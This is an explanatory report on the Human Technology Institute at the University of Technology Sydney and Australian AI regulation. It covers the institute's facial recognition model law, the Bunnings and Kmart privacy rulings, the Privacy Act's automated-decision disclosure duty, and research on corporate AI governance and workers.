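# The Human Technology Institute at the University of Technology Sydney and Australian AI governance

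## The institute and the Australian law it works on

The Human Technology Institute (HTI) at the University of Technology Sydney (UTS) does research and policy work on how Australian organisations should build, use and govern new technology, mostly artificial intelligence (AI). One of its main projects is a model law for facial recognition (software that compares or analyses faces), which is a detailed proposal for legislation that a parliament could adapt. Another, the AI Corporate Governance Program, produces research and guidance for company directors and has also studied workers. HTI has also advised the federal government on mandatory rules for high-risk AI, meaning AI whose use could seriously harm people or society. Australia has no general AI statute, so most of this work concerns how older laws apply to AI and where parliaments should add new ones.

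### Founders and leaders

Edward Santow and Nicholas Davis founded HTI. Ed Husic, then the federal minister for industry and science, launched it on 18 October 2022 in front of 180 guests (Human Technology Institute, 2022). Santow had been Australia's Human Rights Commissioner from 2016 to 2021 and had led the Australian Human Rights Commission's project on AI and human rights. UTS was the project's official university partner, according to GovTech Review's *Ed Santow to lead UTS's responsible tech initiative*, so Santow had worked with the university before becoming a professor there.

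In his launch speech, Santow (2022) explained the institute's purpose through a case from about a decade earlier, when he ran the Public Interest Advocacy Centre, a non-profit. Children as young as 12 came to the centre because police kept "checking" on them at school, in the street and at home in the middle of the night. The centre learned that New South Wales police had put them on a list called the Suspect Target Management Plan. By Santow's account, police made the list with an algorithm trained on the state's criminal justice database. More than half of the children on it were Aboriginal, in a state where Indigenous people are less than 3% of the population. He also mentioned Robodebt, the federal scheme that used automated income calculations to raise unlawful debts against welfare recipients. In both cases a government used fairly ordinary software on people who were badly placed to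 object, whereas much of the international debate is about worries over frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models.

Davis was Head of Society and Innovation at the World Economic Forum in Geneva from 2015 to 2019. His launch speech (Davis, 2022) drew on his later work with Gavi, the international vaccine alliance, during the pandemic, when he helped local partners assess technologies. Many of these technologies came with accuracy claims that nobody had checked locally, and some carried risks of data leaks or dependence on a single vendor.

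Sally Cripps, a statistician, joined as technology director soon after the launch. She came from Data61, the data research network of the national science agency CSIRO, and had earlier directed the Centre for Translational Data Science at the University of Sydney (UTS, 2022). At the start of December 2026, the institute's *Our team* page still listed Cripps, Davis and Santow as directors and Adam Berry as deputy director.

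### The labs and the technical research

HTI divides its work among three labs. The skills lab gives people who buy or oversee AI the knowledge to make sensible decisions about it, including through an online AI course launched to give practising lawyers "strategic expertise". The policy lab drafts rules, and Davis pointed to the facial recognition model law as its typical product. The tools lab develops methods for finding bias in AI systems and for judging how well an organisation governs them. For example, HTI collaborated on a responsible AI framework from the software company Atlassian, HTI's technical advisory partner. The Human Technology Institute (2023) described the framework as a way for any team, in any industry, to reduce unintended bias and other harm when using AI.

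Cripps does a different kind of work. On her appointment she criticised the "superficial use of conventional, big data-driven AI methods" for complex social problems and promised explainable tools that account for uncertainty. She uses Bayesian methods, which start with a range of possible answers and a probability for each, then revise those probabilities as data come in. If the records are thin or patchy, the range stays wide, and whoever has to act on the result can see that. A conventional model can turn the same records into a single confident-looking score.

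The Human Technology Institute's *HTI Fellowships* page lists projects that use the institute's technical skills. One, Thrive, uses data science to find out what makes students finish school well. Others evaluate a support program run by Tresillian, an early-parenting service, and measure how AI assistants affect students' learning. These projects investigate causes, while a good deal of commercial AI stops at prediction. A school that can predict which students will leave early still doesn't know what would keep them there. The technical work also gives HTI some in-house ability to judge the claims about accuracy that its policy proposals often depend on.

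### Funding, partners and advisory roles

The Minderoo Foundation, the philanthropic organisation of the mining billionaire Andrew Forrest and Nicola Forrest, funds the AI Corporate Governance Program. *Awareness to Action*, the Human Technology Institute (HTI)'s August 2025 account of the program, says that the project would not have been possible without Minderoo's money and that the funding would continue through 2025–2027. KPMG Australia (accounting and consulting), Gilbert + Tobin (law) and Atlassian are advisory partners to both the program and HTI as a whole. They contribute expertise, legal advice and introductions to company directors. At the 2022 launch, HTI also named Microsoft, the legal publisher LexisNexis and Transport for NSW, a state government agency, as project partners.

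HTI's leaders also advise governments. In December 2023, HTI announced Santow's appointment to the advisory group for myGov, the federal online services portal. In February 2024, it announced his appointment to the AI Expert Group, which was to advise the federal government on the reforms needed to make AI safe. An undated conference biography, FWD50's *Edward Santow*, also lists the federal Government Service Delivery Advisory Board, the National Quantum Advisory Committee and the New South Wales Government's AI Review Committee. Davis sits on the consultative panel of the Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC), the corporate regulator, according to another undated biography, *Professor Nicholas Davis*. ASIC and HTI co-hosted a symposium for AI regulators in May 2024. Lauren Solomon, who led the corporate program until April 2024, later became a special advisor at the National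 AI Centre, the federal body that publishes AI guidance for business.

The Human Technology Institute (HTI) says it offers "independent expert advice", but the same small group of people helps companies govern AI, takes support from firms that sell AI or advice about it, and sits on bodies that help shape the rules for those firms. HTI's partners page says the partnerships help its labs to "test, validate and benefit from" HTI's products and insights.

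It isn't clear which way the partners' interests would push HTI, because a software vendor would usually prefer lighter rules, while law firms and consultancies earn fees from complicated ones. HTI has also argued for binding rules on facial recognition and high-risk AI that would apply to companies much like its partners, which counts against the idea that it simply advocates for their interests. It seems more plausible that the partnerships affect which organisations HTI presents as good examples. Its corporate program published case studies of three "leading organisations": the telecommunications company Telstra, KPMG and UTS itself. A guide for directors that HTI co-wrote in 2026 includes a case study of Atlassian's process for reviewing technology. These accounts may well be accurate, but they are less independent than audits.

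The main visible safeguard is disclosure. *Awareness to Action* names the funder, the three firms and the individuals at each who helped. It contains no dollar figures and no rule on who steps aside when a partner has a stake in a piece of advice. Publishing such a rule would be an easy improvement for an institute this close to both sides.

### Existing law, applied to AI

In December 2025 the federal government confirmed in its National AI Plan that it would not introduce a standalone AI act. It would rely on existing laws and consider targeted changes where gaps appeared. In September 2024 the government had proposed mandatory guardrails, a set of ten legal duties for high-risk AI. The plan ended, at least for now, the prospect of a general statute built on them. The laws that govern AI in Australia are still mostly technology-neutral, meaning they apply whatever technology an organisation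 uses.

The AICD's *A Director's Guide to AI Governance* (2026), which HTI wrote with the Australian Institute of Company Directors (AICD), lists the main statutes. An invented example shows how they fit together. Suppose a large retailer buys an AI system to rank job applicants:

- The Privacy Act 1988 governs how the retailer collects and uses the applicants' personal information.
- If the system learned from past hiring decisions and marks women down, the retailer may have breached discrimination law. Indirect discrimination counts too.
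- If the vendor exaggerated what the system could do, it may have broken the Australian Consumer Law, which bans misleading conduct in trade.
- If the system significantly changes the work of the retailer's own recruitment staff, the Fair Work Act and most industrial awards will often oblige the retailer to consult them first.

Work health and safety law, copyright and the law of negligence can also apply. Company directors have a duty to act with reasonable care and diligence, and ASIC has said that this duty extends to a company's use of AI.

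HTI has spent years telling company leaders that existing law amounts to real regulation of AI. Its staff found that many of them took the lack of an AI act to mean a "wild west". Joseph Longo, then the chair of ASIC, rejected that phrase in a speech at an HTI symposium in January 2024, which HTI cites as an endorsement. But Longo titled the speech "We're Not There Yet: Current Regulation Around AI May Not Be Sufficient". The laws do apply, but they mostly work after somebody has noticed a harm and can prove it. A rejected applicant, for example, may never learn that software did the ranking. The public also seems doubtful. The Human Technology Institute (2025) cited research by Nicole Gillespie of the University of Melbourne and KPMG in which only 30% of Australians thought current safeguards were sufficient.

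Australia has no federal human rights act, and its constitution expressly protects only a few rights. Victoria, Queensland and the Australian Capital Territory have human rights statutes, but these mainly bind public authorities there. The Australian Human Rights Commission, Santow's former employer, investigates complaints of unlawful discrimination and tries to settle them by conciliation. Someone who objects to an AI system on broader grounds, such as its effect on free assembly, has to find a more specific federal law that applies. Santow called the advancement of human rights HTI's "reason for being", but in federal law the institute has to pursue that aim by turning rights into particular duties under individual statutes.

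The Office of the Australian Information Commissioner (OAIC) is the most important regulator for AI that handles personal information. It enforces the Privacy Act against federal agencies, organisations with an annual turnover above $3 million, and some others, so many small businesses fall outside the Act. The OAIC investigates, handles complaints and publishes guidance. It also oversees freedom of information.

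### The duty to disclose automated decisions

On 10 December 2026 a new transparency duty begins under the Privacy Act. Parliament passed it in 2024, and the OAIC's *Automated Decision-Making Transparency Obligation (APP 1) Issues Paper* (2026) reproduces the legal text. An organisation must include information about automated decisions in its privacy policy when all of these conditions hold:

1. It has arranged for a computer program to make a decision, or to do something "substantially and directly related" to making one.
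2. It is reasonable to expect that the decision could have a significant effect on an individual's rights or interests.
3. The program uses personal information about that individual in doing so.

The policy must then set out the kinds of personal information such programs use, the kinds of decisions they make alone, and the kinds in which they do a substantial part of the work. A refusal or failure to decide counts as a decision, and effects include benefits as well as harms. The statute's examples are decisions that grant or refuse a benefit under legislation, or that affect someone's rights under a contract or access to a significant service.

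The term "computer program" is broad. It covers simple rule-based software as well as machine learning and chatbots, and can include a program that only recommends a decision to a human. The duty tends to fall on the organisation that uses a system (the deployer) more than on the one that builds it (the developer). The OAIC's examples of an organisation that has "arranged for" a decision include one that buys another company's AI to rank job applicants, and an employer that lets staff draft performance assessments with a chatbot when those assessments determine promotions. A developer that hosts software for approving customer applications, but doesn't use it itself, may have no duty to disclose.

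The duty does little for the person affected by a decision. The OAIC acknowledges that it creates no right to contest the decision or request information about it, and no obligation to notify anyone. Organisations can also leave out commercially confidential details of their systems. The rejected applicant in the example above could read in the retailer's privacy policy that it uses software to rank candidates, but would not learn how the software ranked her. Western Australia has gone further by requiring bodies under its own privacy law, since 1 July 2026, to notify people of significant automated decisions, explain on request how the automation works, and let them ask for a human to intervene.

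An earlier review gives some reason to doubt that organisations will disclose much unprompted. In October 2025 the OAIC looked at 23 federal agencies with statutory authority to automate decisions, all of which already had to publish information about how they operate. Only 17% disclosed that they used automation in decisions. Going by outside sources, another 9% were probably using it without disclosing it in that information. The OAIC couldn't tell whether the remaining 74% used it. Some of those agencies may not automate any decisions, so the figures don't measure concealment, but a member of the public searching the same material couldn't have found out either.

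Much of the disclosure duty's effect will depend on guidance and enforcement. On 30 September 2026, the regulator, the OAIC, published material for organisations in *New resources on transparency for use of AI and automated decision-making* (2026). On 3 December, a week before the duty's start date, the OAIC (2026) announced that it had used new powers to issue infringement and compliance notices for the first time. Section 13K of the Privacy Act lists the disclosure duty, so an organisation with a deficient privacy policy could also receive an infringement notice.

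## A model law for facial recognition

HTI's model law slightly predates the institute's official launch. In *Facial recognition technology* (September 2022), Davis, Perry and Santow outlined what an Australian law should contain and urged the federal Attorney-General to turn the outline into a bill. The law would apply to companies, governments and individuals that develop or deploy facial recognition. UTS funded the work, and the authors acknowledge a Microsoft donation to a related UTS program. Their expert advisers included people from Microsoft, the New South Wales police and the Human Rights Law Centre, a legal advocacy group. The authors did not ask the advisers to endorse the result.

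### Three uses of a face

Facial verification, or one-to-one matching, checks whether people are who they claim to be. The software compares a new image with a single stored record, as a phone does when it unlocks.

Facial identification, or one-to-many matching, compares a new image with a whole database to find out who somebody is. It usually returns the stored faces that score above a similarity threshold.

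Facial analysis software infers something about a person, such as their age, health, mood or intentions, without needing to identify them. Davis and colleagues worry most about this kind of facial recognition because so much of it is unproven. They compare one claimed ability, predicting sexual orientation from a photograph, to phrenology.

Even a small error rate produces many mistakes when a system scans crowds. About a million travellers pass through Sydney Airport in a week, so an error rate of 1% would produce about 10,000 wrong results. When the US standards agency NIST tested 293 one-to-many algorithms, the share of true matches they missed ranged from a few tenths of a per cent to more than half. Algorithms that did very well on good photographs could fail over 20% of the time on poor ones, and false matches were more common for women and people of colour. Those tests date from 2022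 or earlier and accuracy was already improving, so a good system today probably does better. But a more accurate system is also a better tool for mass surveillance, so errors are not the only reason for a law.

### The gaps in privacy law

The Privacy Act treats biometric data as "sensitive information", which an organisation generally needs consent to collect. Davis and colleagues found several gaps in this protection:

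- Like many small businesses, political parties and media organisations are exempt from the Act.
- Police can collect sensitive information without consent if it is "reasonably necessary" for their work, which the authors consider a broad exception.
- Facial analysis that identifies nobody may not count as biometric, however personal its guesses are.
- The express duty to assess privacy impacts before starting a risky project falls on government agencies, not companies.

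Enforcement had also been limited. In 2021 the Information Commissioner found that Clearview AI, a US company, had built a database of more than three billion images without people's consent, copying many from social media and other websites. She also found that the Australian Federal Police had used the service without first assessing its effect on privacy. She ordered the company to stop these practices and the police to stop using the service, but the police had already run their searches.

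### How the assessment works

Under the model law, a developer or deployer would have to complete a Facial Recognition Impact Assessment before using a system on anyone. The first step is to describe the use, the people it affects and the risk to their human rights. Five factors determine the risk, and the assessor rates each as moderate, significant or extreme:

1. **Place.** Streets and shops start at extreme, stadiums and pubs at significant, and workplaces, schools and homes at moderate.
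2. **Function.** Verification starts at moderate, identification at significant and analysis at extreme.
3. **Performance.** The assessor considers accuracy in real conditions, differences between demographic groups, and security. This factor has no fixed starting point.
4. **Role in decisions.** If the output contributes to a decision with a legal or similarly significant effect on someone, the rating starts at significant. Automation tends to raise it.
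5. **Consent.** The rating starts at moderate if everyone can freely refuse, significant if some people can't, and extreme if a large proportion can't.

A system is presumed to be base-level risk if every factor is rated moderate, elevated risk if the highest rating is significant, and high risk if the highest rating is extreme. An assessor can argue for a lower level by pointing to the circumstances and safeguards.

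Read literally, the presumption is very strict. It would cover unlocking a phone with your face on a public street, because the street is an "extreme" place, though few people would want a law that treats this as high risk. Much therefore depends on when the presumption can be set aside, and the organisation that wants to use the system is the first to decide that.

In the second step, the assessor declares the system's known limits, including test results for different groups, and what has been done about them. Completed assessments go on a public, searchable register, though registration doesn't imply that the regulator approves. To limit the paperwork, a business could rely on the developer's assessment of a base-level system if it registers that it is doing so and keeps to the stated conditions of use. A person using such a system non-commercially, such as to sort family photos, wouldn't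 have to register anything.

### Duties at each level

Even at base level, the model law would remove the Privacy Act's exemptions and exceptions for anyone who develops or deploys facial recognition. All face data would count as sensitive information. Deployers would have to tell people about the system at the time and place of use, and let them refuse. Someone who refuses should have a substantially similar way to enter the shop or venue or use the service, unless facial recognition is the only practical way to decide who gets in.

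The deployer of an elevated-risk system must also complete its own assessment, train its staff and provide human review of significant decisions. It owes a duty of care to the people it scans, who could take action if it breached that duty.

The model law prohibits high-risk systems, with three exceptions. One allows the regulator to authorise a system, such as a phone app that reads facial expressions for a blind user, if the applicant shows that it can manage the risks to human rights. Another allows academic researchers to use high-risk systems under the supervision of a body such as a public university, so long as the research doesn't produce significant decisions about people.

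The third exception, for police and security agencies, has the most conditions. The regulator must approve each assessment in advance, and the system must perform close to the best in the world. Police could use high-risk systems only for serious crimes (the suggested threshold is a minimum sentence of three years), to identify the dead, or in some missing-person cases. A match could never be the sole evidence of identity. Police would need a "face warrant", limited in time and purpose, from a judge or similar independent authority to scan members of the public live or routinely.

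Police in Western Australia began a live facial recognition trial from a marked van in June 2026. They did not consult the state's privacy commissioner, McConvey (2026) reported in *Western Australia privacy commissioner not consulted on police facial recognition trial*. If the state had adopted the model law, the police would have needed the regulator's approval and a warrant.

A technical standard would cover details such as encryption, audit logs, image quality and testing across demographic groups. It would have legal force but add no duties of its own, and a minister or agency could update it faster than parliament can amend an act.

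The regulator, most obviously the OAIC, could audit assessments on its own initiative and replace a company's risk rating with its own. It could also decide complaints from people whose faces a system had scanned. Failing to complete or register an assessment would bring a civil penalty, and the regulator or a court could order the deployer to stop using the system in the meantime. Davis and colleagues don't propose penalty amounts or a budget, though they say the government would have to fund the new work. Funding matters a lot in a self-assessment scheme, because a regulator that can't afford to check the register must rely on companies' own ratings.

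### A shop that scans everyone

Suppose a shop scans the face of every customer, compares it with a list of suspected offenders and asks anyone who matches to leave. Davis and colleagues rate the separate features of such a system but don't assess this one as a whole. The table applies their rules to it.

| Factor | The shop's system | Likely minimum rating |
|---|---|---|
| Place | A shop open to anyone | Extreme |
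| Function | One-to-many identification | Significant |
| Performance | Security-camera images of varying quality | Depends on testing |
| Role in decisions | A match can lead to exclusion | Significant |
| Consent | A sign at the door, with no way to shop unscanned | Significant |

The system would be presumed high risk, so the shop couldn't switch it on without an exception. It isn't doing academic research, and the police exception expressly excludes companies that want to prevent theft, so the shop would need the regulator's authorisation. Consent could still be a problem, because a thief who can opt out of the scan will do so. The outline doesn't settle whether the regulator could waive consent for a shop.

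### Bunnings

The hardware chain Bunnings ran a system much like this in 62 stores in New South Wales and Victoria between November 2018 and November 2021. According to the law firm Gadens' *Facial recognition technology on trial*, the software converted each visitor's face into a set of numbers and compared it with a database of people whom Bunnings knew or reasonably suspected to have been involved in violence, threats, serious theft, organised retail crime or refund fraud. If there was no match, the software deleted the numbers within about four milliseconds.

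Privacy Commissioner Carly Kind ruled against Bunnings in a decision made in October 2024 and published that November. She found that Bunnings had collected the sensitive information of probably hundreds of thousands of people without consent, and that the intrusion was out of proportion to the problem. Bunnings asked the Administrative Review Tribunal to reconsider.

On 4 February 2026 the tribunal ruled that Bunnings did not need consent to collect face data. It agreed with Kind that holding the data for even four milliseconds counts as collecting it, but found that two exceptions in the Privacy Act applied. These cover acting on suspected unlawful activity and preventing serious threats to safety. Both depend on whether the organisation reasonably believed the collection was necessary. The tribunal tested that belief by asking whether the system suited the problem, whether less intrusive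 measures would have worked, and whether the benefits were in proportion to the loss of privacy. It gave weight to evidence of repeated violence, the size and layout of the stores, and the fact that Bunnings sells axes and other items that could be used as weapons.

Bunnings lost on the other issues. It hadn't properly told customers about the facial recognition, mentioned it in its privacy policy, or done a formal privacy assessment. The company argued that disclosure would have tipped off offenders, but the tribunal said it might have deterred them. In Bunnings (2026), the managing director, Mike Schneider, welcomed the ruling and accepted that the company "didn't get everything right".

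Kind did not appeal. In the OAIC's *Privacy Commissioner statement on Administrative Review Tribunal’s Bunnings decision*, she told retailers to treat the case as a "useful case study, rather than a green light". Margarita Vladimirova, a legal academic at Monash University, was more worried. In *Bunnings decision may open door to facial recognition surveillance free-for-all*, she argued that organisations could now justify scanning people without consent by offering a story about risk backed by personal statements. That probably understates how demanding the tribunal's test is, since Bunnings had to support its belief with a good deal of evidence. But she is right that the test depends on the needs and beliefs of the organisation doing the scanning, and a customer's refusal does not affect the result.

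### Kmart

Kmart, which like Bunnings belongs to the conglomerate Wesfarmers, used facial recognition against refund fraud in 28 stores between June 2020 and July 2022. Kind (2025) describes the system in *Commissioner Initiated Investigation into Kmart Australia Limited (Privacy)*. Cameras captured everyone at the entrance and again at the returns counter. The system compared each face at the counter with stored images of the store's visitors and with a list of suspected fraudsters shared between the stores. If a refund request looked suspicious, staff could view footage of that customer entering the store. Kmart therefore had to store ordinary shoppers' faces for a while, whereas Bunnings discarded them almost immediately.

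On 26 August 2025 Kind found that Kmart had breached the Privacy Act by collecting this information without consent or proper notice. She ordered an apology and a public explanation, and told the company not to repeat the practice. iTnews' *Kmart Australia's use of facial recognition breached privacy* quotes her as saying that the system may have been effective and convenient, but this didn't make it reasonable to believe that scanning every visitor was necessary. Wesfarmers responded that refund-related incidents had since spiked.

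The retailer has a harder case than Bunnings did, because refund fraud is mostly about money. But some incidents involved violence or threats, and the exception for unlawful activity doesn't require danger to anyone. The tribunal is reviewing the decision, and hearings are due in early 2027, according to the OAIC's *Privacy Commissioner publishes updated guidance on facial recognition in retail spaces*.

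Retailers are moving to use facial recognition in the meantime. Bunnings will resume using it from early 2027, starting in South Australia, according to iTnews' *Bunnings to deploy facial recognition from early 2027*. The supermarket chains Coles and Woolworths were running trials by September 2026, the Hawkesbury Gazette's *Is your supermarket scanning your face?* (2026) reported.

### What the model law would have changed

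The biggest difference is timing. The tribunal ruled more than four years after Bunnings turned its cameras off. Under the model law, the company would have needed authorisation before it scanned its first customer in 2018, and its assessment would have been public.

Under the model law, Bunnings also could not have used the argument that won its case, because the law removes the Privacy Act's exceptions for facial recognition. It could still have asked the regulator for authorisation, and the regulator would have considered much the same questions about necessity and proportion as the tribunal did. But the regulator would probably have been the OAIC, whose commissioner thought the system disproportionate. The tribunal could replace her judgement with its own, whereas the outline mentions only judicial review, in which a court corrects errors of law. Bunnings might well have been refused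 authorisation and been unable to overturn the refusal.

Whether that would be a better result depends on how much one trusts the regulator's judgment over the tribunal's. A parliament could keep the requirement for advance approval and still let the tribunal reconsider refusals, which seems sensible. For Kmart, the model law would most likely have led to the same result Kind reached, but before the company had stored anyone's face.

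### Ban it, regulate it or leave the law alone

The Human Rights Law Centre supported the model law, though one of the Centre's lawyers had advised on it. The Australian Human Rights Commission supported it in principle and wanted a moratorium until a law exists.

The argument for a ban is that some harms remain even with good safeguards. People who expect cameras to recognise them may stay away from protests, even if the system is accurate and the police have a warrant. Rules can also make a practice seem respectable without restricting it much. The American Civil Liberties Union of Washington opposed the state's facial recognition law because it considered the enforcement too weak.

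Davis and colleagues call moratoria a "limited and blunt instrument". San Francisco's 2019 restrictions, for instance, apply to city departments but not private companies. A total ban would also end uses that help people, such as apps that tell blind users who is in front of them.

These are decent arguments against a permanent or total ban, but weak ones against the Commission's proposal for a temporary halt to the most dangerous uses, which would leave the apps alone and end once a law was in place. The model law would also prohibit high-risk uses by default, so the two sides mostly disagree about what should happen while parliament decides. Four years on, the Commission's concern about that interval looks well founded. HTI itself later proposed giving a minister the power to prohibit a technology.

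Others think the existing law is good enough. On the day of the Bunnings ruling the OAIC praised the Privacy Act's "technologically-neutral approach", a point Kind also makes in *Is there a place for facial recognition in Australian society*. Kind later said the case showed that the Act can balance privacy against safety, and she has denied that her decisions amount to a ban. Bunnings did breach the Act through its poor notices and missing risk assessment, and since 2025 a new law has also let people sue over serious invasions of privacy (Mallesons, *Privacy Law Annual Update 2025*, 2025). None of this closes the gaps that HTI identified, though. A shop small enough to be exempt from the Privacy Act can still scan faces without meeting any of the tests that Bunnings had to meet.

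Retailers mainly want permission to act against repeat offenders. The industry body, the Australian Retail Council, says that 10% of offenders are responsible for around 60% of retail crime incidents. Kelly (2026) reports in *Retailers welcome WA’s facial recognition tech trail* that 81% of Australians in the Council's polling supported using the technology to identify people who had threatened staff with a weapon. In the OAIC's survey, the share who consider facial recognition one of their biggest privacy risks rose from 27% in 2023 to 45% in 2026. These results are compatible because the Council asked about identifying people who had made such threats, but a shop has to scan everyone to find them.

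### What parliaments have done

No Australian parliament appears to have enacted the model law by December 2026. It came closest in February 2023, when the Attorney-General's review of the Privacy Act referred to it favourably and endorsed risk assessment for facial recognition in principle, according to the Human Technology Institute. In response, HTI repeated its call for a dedicated law.

Parliaments have instead regulated particular uses. South Australia has required larger gaming venues to use approved facial recognition to identify barred gamblers since December 2020. The federal Identity Verification Services Act 2023 governs the government's matching services and mostly limits them to one-to-one checks. This is consistent with the model law, which classes verification as the least risky kind of facial recognition, but the Act has no general system of risk levels and doesn't cover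 cameras in shops.

In December 2023 HTI also published a report on the use of face verification in the New South Wales government's digital identity scheme. Under the model law, one-to-one matching, which compares a face with a single record, starts at moderate risk. A scheme like this would probably rate higher, because verification can determine whether someone gets a government service. If people had another way to prove their identity, the model law's factors would point to elevated risk. If they had no alternative, the consent rating would be extreme and the system would be presumptively prohibited.

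## How companies govern AI and involve their workers

Since September 2022, staff of HTI's AI Corporate Governance Program have tried to persuade directors and executives to manage AI better under existing laws.

### Where companies stood in 2023

Between December 2022 and April 2023, Lauren Solomon, Nicholas Davis and their colleagues gathered evidence from more than 300 Australian directors and executives through surveys, interviews and workshops. The Human Technology Institute (HTI) published the results that May as *The State of AI Governance in Australia*. Almost two-thirds of organisations were using AI or actively planning to, according to HTI's *Advancing AI Corporate Governance in Australia*. The top uses were customer service, marketing and sales, clerical work, human resources and product development, which meant many of these systems dealt directly with customers, staff or job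 applicants.

The Human Technology Institute's *Corporate leaders take note* (2023) concluded that organisations were routinely deploying AI without clear strategies or adequate safeguards. The institute later said that most of the 268 leaders who answered the survey didn't know where or how their own organisation used AI. The two-thirds figure is therefore hard to rely on and probably too low, because leaders can't report uses they don't know about.

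Leaders could easily miss "shadow AI", where staff use tools such as ChatGPT for work without permission. The AICD and HTI cite a 2023 poll of IT governance professionals in Australia and New Zealand, in which 63% said employees used generative AI. Only 36% of organisations expressly allowed it, and 11% had a comprehensive policy on it.

HTI's study also explained that company directors must act with care and diligence, in good faith and for a proper purpose. These duties bind directors personally, whereas privacy and consumer law mostly bind the company. In 2024 ASIC said that, to meet their duty of care, directors should know how their company uses AI, what risks are reasonably foreseeable, and how far they themselves rely on AI-generated information. Most of the leaders in HTI's survey fell short of that standard.

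ASIC's last point has since come up in court. In *ASIC v Bekier* (2026), Justice Michael Lee saw nothing inherently wrong with directors using AI to help them read board papers, but he warned against a "quiet normalisation of private reliance" on computer summaries without an agreed policy.

### Newer figures

HTI ran another survey in late 2025, of 419 directors, senior executives and other decision-makers. The AICD and HTI report that 90% of the respondents' organisations were using AI or planning to, up from 64% in the earlier research. About a third had at least one use for AI agents, which plan and carry out several steps towards a goal with some independence. The National AI Centre's figures for 2025 are lower. They show that 82% of businesses with 200 to 500 employees and 33% of micro-businesses had adopted AI.

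The Governance Institute of Australia's *2025 AI Deployment and Governance Survey Report* draws on responses from 344 people in a wide range of roles and organisations, and on five case studies. It describes gaps in governance, too little training, and uncertainty about how to measure the return on AI. HTI had heard much the same complaints two years earlier.

The surveys show the same general direction, but their figures don't form a trend. HTI surveyed people who run organisations, while the Governance Institute surveyed people in many different jobs. "Using or planning to use" also includes companies that haven't started, whereas the National AI Centre's figures cover only those that have adopted AI. The rise from 64% to 90% in HTI's surveys compares two different groups of respondents, and leaders who answer surveys about AI are probably keener on it than most. Adoption has clearly grown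 a lot, but the 26-point difference is not a reliable measure of that growth.

### Eight elements and one purchase

HTI's main practical advice is in *A Director's Guide to AI Governance*, which it first published with the AICD in June 2024. The guide is mainly for directors of Australia's 300 largest listed companies, and for companies that use AI rather than develop it. A separate checklist is for small businesses and non-profits.

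The 2024 edition divides good governance into eight elements. Take the invented retailer from earlier, whose managers want to buy software that ranks job applicants. Its board could apply the elements like this:

1. **Roles and responsibilities.** The board names an executive who answers for the system, perhaps the head of human resources, and finds out who will choose it, set it up and use it.
2. **Governance structures.** It decides which committee will oversee the software, checks that the committee's charter covers AI, and settles how often managers must report.
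3. **People, skills and culture.** It asks whether recruiters understand what a ranking can't tell them, what training they need, and what will happen to their jobs.
4. **Principles, policies and strategy.** It asks what problem the software solves. A retailer that gets ten applications for each job may not have one.
5. **Practices, processes and controls.** It sets how much risk the company will accept and makes sure that somebody has investigated the vendor, including any tests for bias.
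6. **Supporting infrastructure.** Managers add the software to an inventory of the company's AI and show how they will protect applicants' data.
7. **Stakeholder engagement and impact assessment.** Managers talk to recruiters and applicants, including people with disabilities. The board considers whether rejected applicants will get an explanation and a way to appeal.
8. **Monitoring, reporting and evaluation.** Managers track whom the software favours and report the results to the board, which may also want an outside check.

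The Privacy Act's new disclosure duty gives a rejected applicant no right to contest a decision. The seventh element could give her more, but only if the board chooses to provide it.

### What the 2026 edition changed

In June 2026 HTI and the AICD replaced the eight elements with a four-part model: strategy, structure, practices and "enablers", such as technology and staff skills. Most of the old advice remains under the new headings. Stakeholder engagement, previously in the same element as impact assessment, is now one of three enablers. Davis said in UTS's *Navigating AI governance* that the update reflects advances in AI and, more importantly, what HTI had learned from company leaders since 2024.

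Much of the new material concerns AI agents. An agent can misinterpret its goal and do something nobody authorised, and if it runs around the clock, its errors can accumulate before anyone checks its work. HTI and the AICD suggest that companies write down which tasks an agent may perform, limit what it can read or change, and keep logs of its actions.

They also added a method for judging whether AI is worth the money, in which a board looks at one use at a time and tests three assumptions. The retailer's board would check how many recruiters use the rankings, whether the time saved leads to anything valuable, such as filling jobs sooner, and whether the rankings are accurate enough to rely on. The costs include training and quality checks as well as the vendor's fees.

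HTI seems to have softened its view that AI needs separate governance structures. In 2024, it considered existing IT risk frameworks "largely unsuited" to governing AI. In 2026, HTI and the AICD expected many organisations to manage AI risks through their existing risk frameworks, and thought a dedicated AI committee might be unnecessary.

Telstra's first AI risk council overlapped with other teams, and there were concerns about whether it could keep up with demand. Telstra redesigned it to consider only AI-specific risks and removed the checks that its privacy and cyber security controls already covered. This is sensible for a company with good existing controls, but if a company with poor ones does the same, their weaknesses will extend to its AI.

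Responsibility for AI at the top of companies is also still somewhat unclear. In HTI's late-2025 survey, 52.9% of leaders named the chief executive among those mainly responsible for keeping AI safe and lawful, but only 21.8% named the board. In the guide's foreword, industry minister Tim Ayres describes boards as "ultimately accountable".

### Lessons from persuading directors

At a symposium in January 2024, the Human Technology Institute asked 90 people from government, business and civil society which of the eight elements got the most attention and which were hardest. The institute's *Awareness to Action* reports that many organisations had principles, policies and committees, but fewer had put them into practice with clear accountability, controls or monitoring. The hardest elements were engaging stakeholders, building skills and culture, and monitoring.

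HTI also cites the *Australian Responsible AI Index 2024*, in which 78% of organisations said their AI use followed responsible practices but only 29% said they had implemented such practices. This gap is a good reason to be careful with surveys in which companies describe their own governance.

HTI also found that directors responded to short documents, checklists and examples from their peers, and wanted to know what AI requires beyond ordinary good governance. Finding companies for case studies and negotiating with them took a lot of time. Membership bodies were the best way to reach large numbers of directors. The AICD shared the 2024 resources with its 52,000 members, and people downloaded them more than 8,000 times in the first week. HTI also noticed that vendors often drive a company's governance priorities, because they build AI into products the company already uses.

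HTI advises presenting AI governance as a source of value, not just as protection against risk. This is probably the best way to get a busy board's attention, but it works only for the parts of governance that benefit the company financially. Software that monitors staff closely or sets them punishing targets may well be profitable, at least for a while, so a board that cares mainly about value has little reason to give it up.

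### Nurses, public servants and shop workers

For its report *Invisible Bystanders* (2024), the Human Technology Institute commissioned the research company Essential to study workers in three industries. Essential first held 12 interviews with union representatives and workers, four for each industry, between December 2023 and February 2024. In February and March, 82 other workers joined two-week online discussion groups. Each day they worked, they noted in a journal any AI or automation they had come across and what would have happened without it. They also discussed examples and scenarios. Essential then invited 39 of them to 90-minute video discussions, the last of them in April.

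The 29 nurses liked many of their tools. They found sepsis screening reassuring and thought automated notes could free up time for patients. But vital-sign monitors raised so many false alarms that staff started to ignore them. One nurse described facial recognition that was meant to confirm babies' identities before they received medication. It kept failing to match them, so staff constantly overrode it. Nurses also wanted to know who would be blamed if they followed a wrong recommendation.

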